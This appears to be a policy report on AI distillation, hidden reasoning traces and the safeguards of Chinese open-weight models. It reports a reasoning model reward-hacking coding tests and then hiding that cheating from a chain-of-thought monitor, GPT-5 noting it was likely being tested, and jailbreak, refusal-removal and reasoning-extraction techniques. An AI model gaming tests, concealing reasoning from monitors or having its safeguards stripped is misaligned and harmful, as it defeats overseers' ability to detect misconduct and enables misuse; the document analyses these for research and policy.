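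People who train models tend to think distillation plays a smaller part. Lambert does not consider it a "crucial factor" in the Chinese developers' post-training, and thinks any effect on the gap would be hard to measure. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and that the big improvements come afterwards. It adds that Chinese developers could hire experts at home to write the same material, but that distillation is much cheaper and less trouble. Zyphra also distils from other models, so the author has experience of the technique but also has some interest in defending it.

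*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected (separate from Lambert's), predicts that ending distillation for good would set some Chinese developers back only temporarily. Independent companies such as Moonshot would suffer most, while ByteDance and Xiaomi could fall back on data from their own products. Researchers could test this prediction if American companies manage to block most distillation. The independents should then lose ground to the big technology firms, at least for a while. If all Chinese developers instead fell well behind and stayed there, the American official would have a much stronger case.

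Developers' spending is another possible source of evidence. A company that can learn from frontier developers should need fewer experiments, and so spend a larger share of its computing budget on final training runs. When MiniMax and Zhipu were preparing to go public, they disclosed how much they spent on computing for research. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent a higher share on final training runs, as expected, but Zhipu did not. It called the evidence inconclusive because it had figures from only three companies. Even a clear pattern would not show whether a company had learned through distillation or from other developers' papers.

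The developers' own training records would be the most useful evidence. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the model's scores after each stage of training, which shows what each stage added. A similar account of Kimi K3 or Alibaba's latest Qwen, with the source of the data at every stage, would show how much the model improved when it trained on Claude's outputs. Moonshot and Alibaba have little reason to publish one while the US government is considering sanctions. Ai2 could run a similar test without them by training two copies of an open model such as Olmo, one with a frontier model's outputs and one without.

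## Why do labs hide their models' reasoning, and what does hiding it achieve?

The leading American companies no longer show customers their models' full reasoning traces, which make very good training data. OpenAI has hidden them since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. At launch, ChatGPT users saw only a summary of the reasoning. Developers who used the API did not get a summary either, although they paid for every reasoning token, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*.

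### OpenAI's reasons in 2024

Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes OpenAI as saying it decided to hide o1's reasoning after weighing several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that reasoning.

OpenAI hoped to read its models' reasoning traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. This works only if the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. If OpenAI trained the traces to follow its content rules or to please readers, the model might learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behavior. OpenAI therefore wanted to leave the traces untrained. But untrained traces can contain offensive or dangerous text, which OpenAI did not want customers to see.

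Six months later, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gave evidence for this worry. During training, a reasoning model had to complete unfinished programs so that they passed a set of tests. It found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all the training tasks, and its traces often included blunt phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI had GPT-4o look for cheating, and GPT-4o caught far more when it could read the traces than when it saw only the model's actions.

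OpenAI then penalised the model whenever GPT-4o spotted such plans in its traces. The model cheated somewhat less, but GPT-4o missed almost all the cheating that remained. (In this part of the experiment GPT-4o read only the traces, so a monitor that also saw the code might have done better.)

This is a good reason to leave traces untrained, but a weaker one to hide them, because a company could show customers the raw text with a warning. Still, a company has a motive to tidy up traces that its customers will read, and hiding them removes some of that motive. DeepSeek, which publishes R1's traces in full, rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language so that people could read it more easily, and checked the reasoning for harmful content in the last stage of training.

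The user-experience reason also has some merit. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found that R1's traces were wordier than summaries or explanations of the same reasoning. But a company could solve this by showing the summary first and letting users open the full trace.

That leaves competitive advantage, which best explains why OpenAI withheld the traces even from developers who asked for them. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, told users in a Reddit Q&A that showing the full reasoning would lead to "competitive distillation", though he knew some users wanted it. A week later OpenAI gave users of its o3-mini model more detailed summaries but still withheld the traces.

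When OpenAI explained in 2024 why it hid o1's reasoning, it did not say that distillation might spread dangerous capabilities. At the time, the company rated o1's cybersecurity risk as low but the risk from biological and other weapons as medium.

### Google and Anthropic switch to summaries

Anthropic at first showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in full when it released the model in February 2025. It said this would help users check and trust Claude's answers and help researchers study whether the model was behaving as intended. It also warned that visible reasoning might help people find jailbreaks, and said it would reconsider the choice for later models.

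Three months later, on 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude 4 and began using a smaller model to summarise long reasoning traces. It said that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need summarising. Customers who wanted the raw text for advanced work could ask its sales team. In its guide for developers, Anthropic said that the summaries prevented misuse, but not what kind of misuse.

Google had made a similar change two days earlier. Until then, developers trying out Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's testing tool could read its raw reasoning. Google replaced this with summaries that included headings and information about when the model used a tool. It said the new format would make Gemini's reasoning easier to understand and debug. Some developers complained that it made both harder, because they had used the raw reasoning to find where a prompt went wrong.

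Neither announcement mentioned distillation. Both companies had good reason to think about it, since DeepSeek had shown in January how much small models could learn from R1's traces. But the timing is only circumstantial evidence of why they changed.

By 2026 the companies were openly linking hidden reasoning to distillation. In February, Anthropic reported that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, and the Frontier Model Forum described the use of such traces as one of the most urgent forms of adversarial distillation. In November, OpenAI described protecting exact traces as a matter of "cyber safety".

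OpenAI had therefore moved from a commercial reason to a safety reason for the same practice. The change is partly justified, because its models had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI also gives a safety reason unrelated to copying, which is that extracting a trace can reveal information the model left out of its answer. For example, a model might work through a dangerous chemical process in its trace and then refuse to describe it in its answer.

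### What a student loses by learning from summaries

In October 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of two student models, one trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning traces and the other on summaries. It tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which a repair counts only if the program then passes its tests. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

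The gap of 8.6 points amounts to 43 problems, too many to attribute to luck in the choice of problems, although scores can also vary between training runs. Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% on this test in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% that November. By this rough measure, the full traces raised the score about as much as six months of Anthropic's own progress in 2025.

But these two scores alone do not show how much the student learned from the summaries. For that, one also needs its score without any training on Claude's outputs. If $b$ is this baseline, the share of the improvement that survives when the student gets summaries is

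$$\frac{71.8-b}{80.4-b}$$

A student that started at 50% would keep 72% of the improvement, so hiding the traces would be a modest obstacle to a distiller. A student that started at 70% would keep only 17%, so hiding them would be a strong defence.

OpenAI made a similar comparison for its November document, using coding and defensive security tasks. Defensive skills matter because someone who can find a flaw to fix it can often exploit it too. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students trained on exact traces did better than students trained on high-level summaries. OpenAI's students also had light reinforcement learning after distillation, which makes the test more realistic.

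### Further training can close the gap

Two months before OpenAI published its results, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues at Oxford and Tübingen argued in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that tests of this kind should include reinforcement learning. They pointed out that earlier studies tested the student immediately after distillation, whereas a real rival would probably keep training it. In their experiments on maths problems, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both.

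They then compared training a student model on full reasoning traces with training it on data based on summaries and final answers. They used an open Qwen model with 14 billion parameters as the teacher because they could see its full reasoning. The student was a Llama model with 3 billion. After reinforcement learning, the student did about as well with the summary-based data as with the full traces, and better in both cases than with reinforcement learning alone. Training on summaries therefore kept most of the benefit of distillation.

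Javaheri and colleagues also used summaries and answers from three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and concluded that a distiller could improve a student's reasoning with those too. They told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about the results, and all three approved publication.

A little probability shows why further training can make up for worse data. In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its successful attempts, so it has to solve a problem at least occasionally. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

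$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose that distillation raises $p$ on a hard problem from 0.1% to 1%. A test that allows one attempt would barely show the change. But over 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 6% to 47%, which gives the student correct solutions to learn from. Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern in their models. Distillation improved first-attempt accuracy less than reinforcement learning did, but it did more to increase the number of problems the student could solve given many attempts. On this account, traces built from summaries can be quite inaccurate and still be useful, as long as they occasionally lead the student to a correct solution.

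OpenAI's result seems to conflict with this, because exact traces kept an advantage even after reinforcement learning. But both findings can be right, because OpenAI's reinforcement learning was light and the tasks differed. A longer run might have reduced the gap. Reinforcement learning takes relatively little compute on maths problems but is slow on software tasks, as DeepSeek found with R1. When it is slow, a student model depends more on good examples.

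Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to combine the two kinds of training only for student models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their results are good evidence that summaries can transfer reasoning skill. But Kimi K3 has almost a thousand times as many parameters, so the results are a weak guide to how much Moonshot or Alibaba would lose by getting summaries from Claude instead of its full reasoning.

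If more reinforcement learning can replace the missing traces, hiding them makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. Rivals would mostly need more computing power, so hidden reasoning should hold back a Chinese developer with few chips more than it would hold back Google.

### How strong a distiller should a test assume?

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich make a broader criticism of such tests, arguing that nobody can say whether a defence works without stating what the distiller can do. They describe a distiller by how many queries it makes, how many different prompts it uses, and what the API lets it send and receive. They assume that it can process the answers on its own computers without limit, since the AI company has no control over that.

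The case study was antidistillation sampling, which alters a teacher model's choice of words so that student models learn less from its reasoning. It used 5,231 school maths problems. In the usual test, the distiller asks each question once and trains on the replies unchanged. At the stronger settings, a student model trained this way did worse than if it had never seen the teacher's answers, so the defence appeared to work very well.

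Libon and colleagues then deleted the repetitive passages that the method tends to produce. This required no extra queries, and it raised the student above its untrained baseline at every setting that left the teacher reasonably accurate. Also doubling the number of queries recovered nearly all the lost accuracy at the three mildest settings. In a further test, letting the distiller choose the first word of each reply added about five percentage points. DeepSeek's API allows this, but Anthropic removed the feature from Claude, starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

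The study did not test summaries, but its argument applies to Anthropic's and OpenAI's comparisons. A distiller that cannot get full traces might buy twice as many answers, discard the bad ones and improve the rest before training on them. A test that gives the student the same number of examples in both conditions, and uses the summaries unchanged, could therefore make hiding the traces look more effective than it is. A convincing test would give the distiller a fixed budget and let it make the best use it could of whatever the API returned. It would then keep training the student until further reinforcement learning added little.

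Libon and colleagues also warn that an overrated defence can be worse than none, because people stop looking for a better one. Likewise, if Congress believed that hiding reasoning stopped distillation, it might worry less about what a rival can still learn from ordinary answers.

Summaries have one advantage over antidistillation sampling because they leave the final answer unchanged, so a customer who only wants a working program loses nothing. Antidistillation sampling makes the teacher's answers worse for everyone. In the ETH Zurich tests, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% when it reduced the teacher's by 20%.

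### What users and researchers lose

Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for customers to check how it reached its answer. O'Shei, who works on AI and robotics, argues that people running AI agents need the reasoning traces because these often give the first sign that an agent is going wrong. With less to read, people may notice the problem only after the agent has done something destructive. He accepts that traces are not always reliable.

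Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile its accounts. The agent cannot find one invoice and guesses the amount. The guess might appear in its reasoning trace, while its answer gives only the total. A summary of the trace that mentions "matching invoices to payments" would be accurate but leave the company unaware of the guess.

The company also pays for the text it cannot read. If the agent writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, about 95% of the output on the bill is hidden. Charging for the reasoning is not unfair in itself, because it improves the answer and costs money to produce. But the company cannot tell whether the agent used those 10,000 tokens to check its work carefully or to repeat the same steps without making progress.

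Outside researchers have lost a source of data. Muennighoff and colleagues could train their student model on Gemini's full reasoning because Google still showed it in early 2025. Academics cannot repeat the experiment on the same terms with a current Gemini model. They also cannot fully check the companies' claims about hidden reasoning. A university would need full traces from Opus 4.8 to repeat Anthropic's comparison, and Anthropic withholds them. Javaheri and colleagues had to use an open model for their own comparison.

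Researchers can still study the traces of open-weight models such as R1 and Qwen. This helps with general questions, such as whether a trace reflects how a model reached its answer. It does not show how Claude or GPT-6 behaves, and companies are giving those models the most responsibility.

Labs may be able to show more reasoning without helping distillers as much. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, had GPT-4o rewrite traces so that each intermediate conclusion came before the steps that led to it. People can follow an argument in this order, perhaps more easily. But a student model writes one token at a time, so if it copies the pattern, it has to state each conclusion before working it out. In one test, this reduced the AIME score of a student with 32 billion parameters from 54.2% to 46.9%. The effect is modest,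 and Libon and colleagues list the method among those tested only against a distiller who asks each question once and uses the replies unchanged.

### Is the labs' own monitoring enough?

The companies answer that they still check the hidden reasoning themselves. OpenAI says it monitors its agents' reasoning, in training and after release, for signs of unsafe behaviour or of acting against the user's goals. It combines this with safety training, tests of behaviour and reviews of the code that agents write.

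This reply is strong, because OpenAI can read every original trace and compare millions of them, so it could notice a rare fault that no single customer would recognise. It also has software to read them, while most customers would never open a 10,000-token trace. If hiding the traces helps keep them faithful to the model's reasoning, it improves OpenAI's monitoring, which indirectly benefits customers.

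But hiding the reasoning also makes models harder for outsiders to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Customers and independent researchers see only the actions, the outputs and a summary of the reasoning.

OpenAI's monitoring also cannot replace a customer's own checks. A general monitor can check for deception or attempts to disable a safeguard, but it is unlikely to flag a guessed invoice that matters to one particular company, or an agent's misunderstanding of an instruction that only the customer could explain.

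The public also can't judge how well the monitoring works. A company that finds something alarming in its model's reasoning has a commercial reason to play it down. To its credit, OpenAI reported the cheating it found in 2025, along with the awkward result that penalising the cheating made it harder to detect, but OpenAI chose what to publish. It also warns that monitoring may stop working, for instance if models' reasoning becomes harder to interpret. If that happened, outsiders would depend on OpenAI to tell them.

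Independent evaluators could fill much of this gap. In 2025 OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read GPT-5's reasoning traces before release. METR found that some contained statements that GPT-5 was probably being tested, which affects how far the test results can be trusted. An evaluator that saw only GPT-5's answers might have missed this.

Such access poses little risk of distillation. METR needs thousands of traces, not millions, and can agree by contract to keep them private and not to train on them. OpenAI and Anthropic could offer the same terms to university researchers, and could let business customers inspect their own agents' traces in a secure viewer that limits copying. A dishonest customer could still copy some of the text, but collecting enough to train a model would be slow and easier to notice. Preventing distillation is therefore a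 good reason not to send full traces to every API account, but it does not justify withholding them from evaluators the companies have vetted.

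## Do distilled copies lose the original model's safeguards?

A distilled model does not inherit the original model's filters, and it learns the original's refusals only if its developer keeps them in the training data. Training on another model's helpful answers can also weaken refusals a model already had. Government testers have found gaps in the safeguards of several models from Chinese developers accused of distillation. But these developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with the weights can remove refusals cheaply, however the developer trained the model.

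### How refusals reach a student

Some safe behaviour transfers to distilled copies. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's outputs mostly copied its style. These models also produced less toxic text than the models they started from, because the ChatGPT text they learned to imitate was itself restrained.

A developer can also filter refusals out of the training data. In May 2023 Eric Hartford, the open-model developer who wrote about OpenAI's terms, took 70,000 instructions with answers from ChatGPT and deleted the examples in which it refused or moralised. He trained a model on the remaining 55,000 or so, called it WizardLM-Uncensored, and argued that people should control what their own models refuse.

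A company can also remove refusals from its training data by accident. If it tests Claude's answers to programming problems and keeps only those that pass, it discards every refusal, because a refusal contains no working program.

A student model might pick up its teacher's caution even from answers that have nothing to do with danger, since other traits can pass through unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers developed the same preference. But the effect failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. Alibaba and Zhipu pretrain their own models, so those models are unlikely to pick up Claude's caution this way.

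Dangerous skills seem to transfer more easily than safeguards. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects, but it published no figures with this claim. The claim is plausible for hacking, since a student that learns to trace a memory error to repair it has learned much of what it needs to exploit one. It is harder to accept for biology without figures, because dangerous laboratory work depends on particular facts, and students in the published experiments learned ways of working better than they learned facts.

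The teacher's filters have some effect on the student. If a filter on Anthropic's servers blocks a working exploit, the exploit never enters the distiller's training data, which may make the student less dangerous, though ordinary coding answers still get through.

### Training can weaken the student's own refusals

A student model may already refuse dangerous requests before distillation begins, so it also matters whether it still refuses them afterward. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues took two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2, and trained them further on harmless instructions and answers. They then asked each model 330 harmful questions.

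"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" reports that training on Alpaca, a dataset of answers from an earlier OpenAI model, weakened the safeguards of two models. The share of test questions that drew harmful answers rose from about 5% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from almost none to 16% for Llama 2. The training was meant to make the models helpful, but it also made them refuse less often.

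The same experiment included a training set called Dolly, which employees of the software company Databricks wrote by hand. Training on Dolly did slightly more damage than training on Alpaca, raising the share of harmful responses to about 34% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 19% for Llama 2. This weakens the idea that distillation itself removes safeguards, since a developer that hired people to write all its training examples would have had much the same problem.

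More recent work has found a similar loss in models that learn from reasoning traces. DeepSeek trained Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had already taught to refuse harmful requests, on R1's outputs. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues compared distilled models like this one with the models they started from and found the distilled versions less safe. The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of distillation, because the weights before and after are both public. But it has no control like Dolly, so a Llama model trained on equally long reasoning written by people might have lost its refusals too.

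A developer can restore refusals with a final round of safety training. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues tried this in *Safety Tax* (2025) with models that had become less safe while learning to reason. The extra training restored much of their safety but lowered their scores on reasoning tests. A company competing on those scores therefore has a reason to do less safety training than it could, whether or not it distilled its model from a rival's.

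Just Security summarises such research as suggesting that adversarial distillation "can erode safety alignment". "Erode" is accurate, but authorised distillation can have the same effect, because the owner's permission doesn't change how training alters the student's weights.

### Anthropic's changing claim

In February 2026, Anthropic said that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". In explaining why, it said more cautiously that such models were "unlikely to retain" the protections American companies build. It warned that dangerous capabilities could then spread "with many protections stripped out entirely".

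In September, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards against misuse of Claude "do not transfer" when an unauthorised lab distils it. This is correct for Claude's filters and account monitoring, but too strong for refusals, which a student model can learn from examples.

In October, Anthropic shifted to claiming that companies had released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards", and gave Zhipu as an example. Researchers can test the February claim by comparing a model before and after distillation, but to test the October claim they have to examine the finished models and whatever protections their developers added.

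If Moonshot distilled Claude without inheriting any of its refusals, then built excellent filters of its own, the February claim would be right and the October claim would be wrong about Moonshot. The word "proportionally" also makes the October claim depend on a model's abilities, since a model that can barely write a working exploit needs less protection than one that can break into a browser. Supporting the October claim therefore requires measuring both a model's dangerous skills and how easily people can get round its safeguards.

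The Frontier Model Forum made the argument more carefully in February, writing that copying capabilities without the corresponding safety measures "may lead to" people using powerful models without appropriate protection. This wording allows for the possibility that a distiller adds its own safety measures.

### Government tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The best independent measurements of accused developers' models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and is part of the US standards agency NIST. NIST summarized an earlier evaluation in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards in more detail. Zhipu, or Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

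| What CAISI tested | Method | How GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 requests, with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most of them, even with the jailbreak |
| Building exploits over many steps | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, with and without jailbreaks | Answered more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese ones |
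| Hostile instructions hidden in emails, calendars and documents | 31 public attacks | Never followed them |

GLM-5.2 evidently had some model-level safeguards. Public jailbreaks often made its answers to harmful questions less detailed, and it seemed harder to hijack than other open-weight models. But its refusals depended heavily on how a request was worded. It usually refused when a user stated a malicious purpose, but it helped build exploits when the user didn't state one. Some gap of this kind is unavoidable, because security staff also build exploits to test their own systems.

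CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards on, as customers get them. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. The comparison is sensible for assessing misuse, because a criminal can run GLM-5.2 the same way. But it can't show how much of the difference came from distillation, since the American models' filters alone might explain it. CAISI also notes that Z.ai's own online service might give different results.

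The dates also limit what the tests can show. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges to Zhipu over 17 days in June and July. If those days were consecutive, they began on 15 June at the earliest, one day before GLM-5.2 came out. The tests therefore show almost nothing about what Zhipu gained or lost from that campaign. Zhipu may have distilled American models earlier, and the NSA, CISA and FBI name Z.ai among the companies that did.

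CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or carrying out simulated attacks, though K3 was well behind the best American models at both. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target. The most capable models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

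K3 was more dangerous against a simulated company network. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave K3 initial access. Still, they concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once given access.

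These results support part of Anthropic's October claim. K3 had a real offensive skill, and nothing in the model prevented testers from using it. But the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' capabilities, so the assessment doesn't compare K3's safeguards with theirs.

Claude Opus 4.6 offers a rough standard for judging whether GLM-5.2's safeguards are proportionate. CAISI found that the two models have similar hacking skills, with Opus 4.6 released four months earlier. Across several tests, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* likewise put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. Proportionate safeguards would make GLM-5.2 about as hard to misuse as Opus 4.6 was for an ordinary customer, but Zhipu can't meet that standard because users can change the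 model.

### Zhipu and GLM-5.3

Anthropic's main example is Zhipu's next model. According to Anthropic's September account, in the first of two campaigns Zhipu used 273 fraudulent accounts to collect reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. In ten days of June, 770,609 exchanges passed through the step that cleaned this material for training, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic says Zhipu also had Claude judge its models' answers, filter training data, and write practice tasks with solutions and tests.

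The second campaign targeted hacking skills. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a program to find hidden text. According to Anthropic, they had another American lab's best model solve the challenges and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. Anthropic does not name the other lab or give the number of exchanges.

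Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic says these safeguards made the attempt less productive until Zhipu gave up, and that Zhipu's staff then switched to the other two models specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. If so, a system-level safeguard limited what Zhipu could copy from Claude Fable, but Zhipu could still copy from other models. The account also suggests that Zhipu sought dangerous skills deliberately rather than just picking them up from ordinary programming data.

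Zhipu has given a different account of where the skill came from. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because a developer can collect a teacher model's solutions to challenges and then let the student model practise on the same ones. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Claude Fable 5.

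Zhipu also took some precautions. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Baptista and Chen reported that month that Zhipu had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Zhipu argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. It then released the 320-billion-parameter model's weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

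These statements came before Anthropic's accusation. Zhipu does not appear to have replied publicly to the accusation itself.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's own tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. They concluded that Zhipu released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Anthropic competes with Zhipu and designed the tests, so an outside replication would be useful. CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier, but Fasano and colleagues cite it for the model's hacking skills.

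*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post that favours running models on one's own computer, gives more of Anthropic's results. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, did so in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. On 100 harder tasks in open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

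Anthropic names Opus 4.6 as one of the models Zhipu exploited, but Opus 4.6 scored zero on these tasks, so GLM-5.3 can't have learned to solve them by copying its solutions. Zhipu could still have used Opus 4.6 as a grader, since checking an exploit is easier than writing one. The rest of the skill must have come from other sources, such as the unnamed American model, Zhipu's own reinforcement learning, or a better base model. Anthropic has not published enough to determine how much each contributed.

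Vonk also reports Anthropic's finding that someone could remove GLM-5.3's safeguards for about $1,200. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same skills can help defenders find and repair flaws. But a defender gains little from removing a model's refusals to attack other people's systems.

### Distillation or published weights?

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add restrictions. Open weights are the obvious alternative explanation for the loss of safeguards.

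Removing the refusals from a downloaded model takes little skill or money. One technique is "abliteration", which CAISI mentions as a reason to treat its jailbreak results as a lower bound on misuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared the internal activity of 13 open American and Chinese models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found a single pattern that largely controlled whether it refused. After they removed the pattern from the weights, the models mostly complied with harmful requests and performed nearly as well as before on ordinary tests.

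Another method is to retrain the model. Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had undone the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without losing its general abilities. Meta, an American company, had put considerable effort into that training, and Llama 2 plays no part in the disputes over distillation. The $1,200 figure for GLM-5.3 is higher, but GLM-5.3 is also about 25 times the size.

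Unmodified American open-weight models have sometimes done almost as badly as Chinese ones. In *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*, Kassianik and Karbasi (2025), of the network company Cisco, tried an automated jailbreak on six models with 50 harmful requests.

| Model | Weights | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 96% |
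| GPT-4o | Closed | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | Closed | 26% |

Out of 50 requests, DeepSeek's and Meta's models differed by two answers, while OpenAI's own two models differed by 30. The work a company put into a particular model's safeguards seems to have mattered more than the company's nationality, at least in early 2025. These models are old, and the best closed models have since gained much stronger filters.

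A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to whether it was distilled. According to Interconnects, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones. So comparing American open-weight models with Chinese ones doesn't separate undistilled models from distilled ones. Distilled models can be well protected. Google, for example, runs its distilled Gemini Flash models on its own computers, where it can filter requests and answers.

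A developer that publishes weights can still take precautions, but it has to rely less on refusals. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as good as possible at hacking and at biological threats, as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even this version was less capable than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. OpenAI published the weights because it thought the model was too weak to do much additional harm even if someone removed its refusals.

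By that standard, Zhipu's real mistake with GLM-5.3 was publishing the weights of a model that could hack almost as well as Mythos Preview. Two weeks of partner testing could improve the model's refusals, but attackers could still remove them once the weights were public. They could have done so just as easily if Zhipu had reached the same skill using only its own data. If Zhipu had distilled the skill but kept the weights on its own servers, it could have screened every request and closed the accounts of people who misused the model.

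## How well do the defences keep capabilities from spreading?

AI companies cannot stop another developer from publishing its weights, but they can make it harder to collect the outputs of their own models. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that new defences had sharply reduced how much hidden reasoning distillers could extract, but their figures do not measure how capable a rival becomes. The defences probably delay the spread of capabilities more than they prevent it, and cause some trouble for ordinary customers.

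### How the defences work

A distiller can get hidden reasoning without hacking into a company's servers. OpenAI says the operators of the July campaign, which it partly attributed to Moonshot, manipulated the model until it repeated its reasoning, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

One defence is adversarial training, in which a company attacks its own model and trains it to resist. Classifiers are a second barrier if that fails. OpenAI's classifiers check requests and responses, and O'Shei reports that they also check what the model sends to outside software tools.

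The companies also limit how customers can reuse reasoning. A program that continues a conversation with Claude sends back the earlier messages and Claude's earlier reasoning, which is in a protected form. Claude Platform Docs' *Preserved thinking* explains that newer Claude models can use that reasoning only if nothing before it has changed. This makes it harder for a distiller to keep rewriting a conversation until Claude reveals the reasoning. Older models cannot read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so a distiller cannot take that reasoning to a model with weaker defences. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning works only for the organisation that made the request.

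Other defences restrict who can hold an account. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, which distillers had often used to get access. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt. OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to DoNews's *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施* (2026), a Chinese news item. That number could mean either that OpenAI catches most distillers or that they can easily open new accounts.

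Banning accounts quickly matters more than banning many of them. In the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each. If Anthropic had closed every account after 70 exchanges, the distillers would have needed ten times as many accounts to collect the same data.

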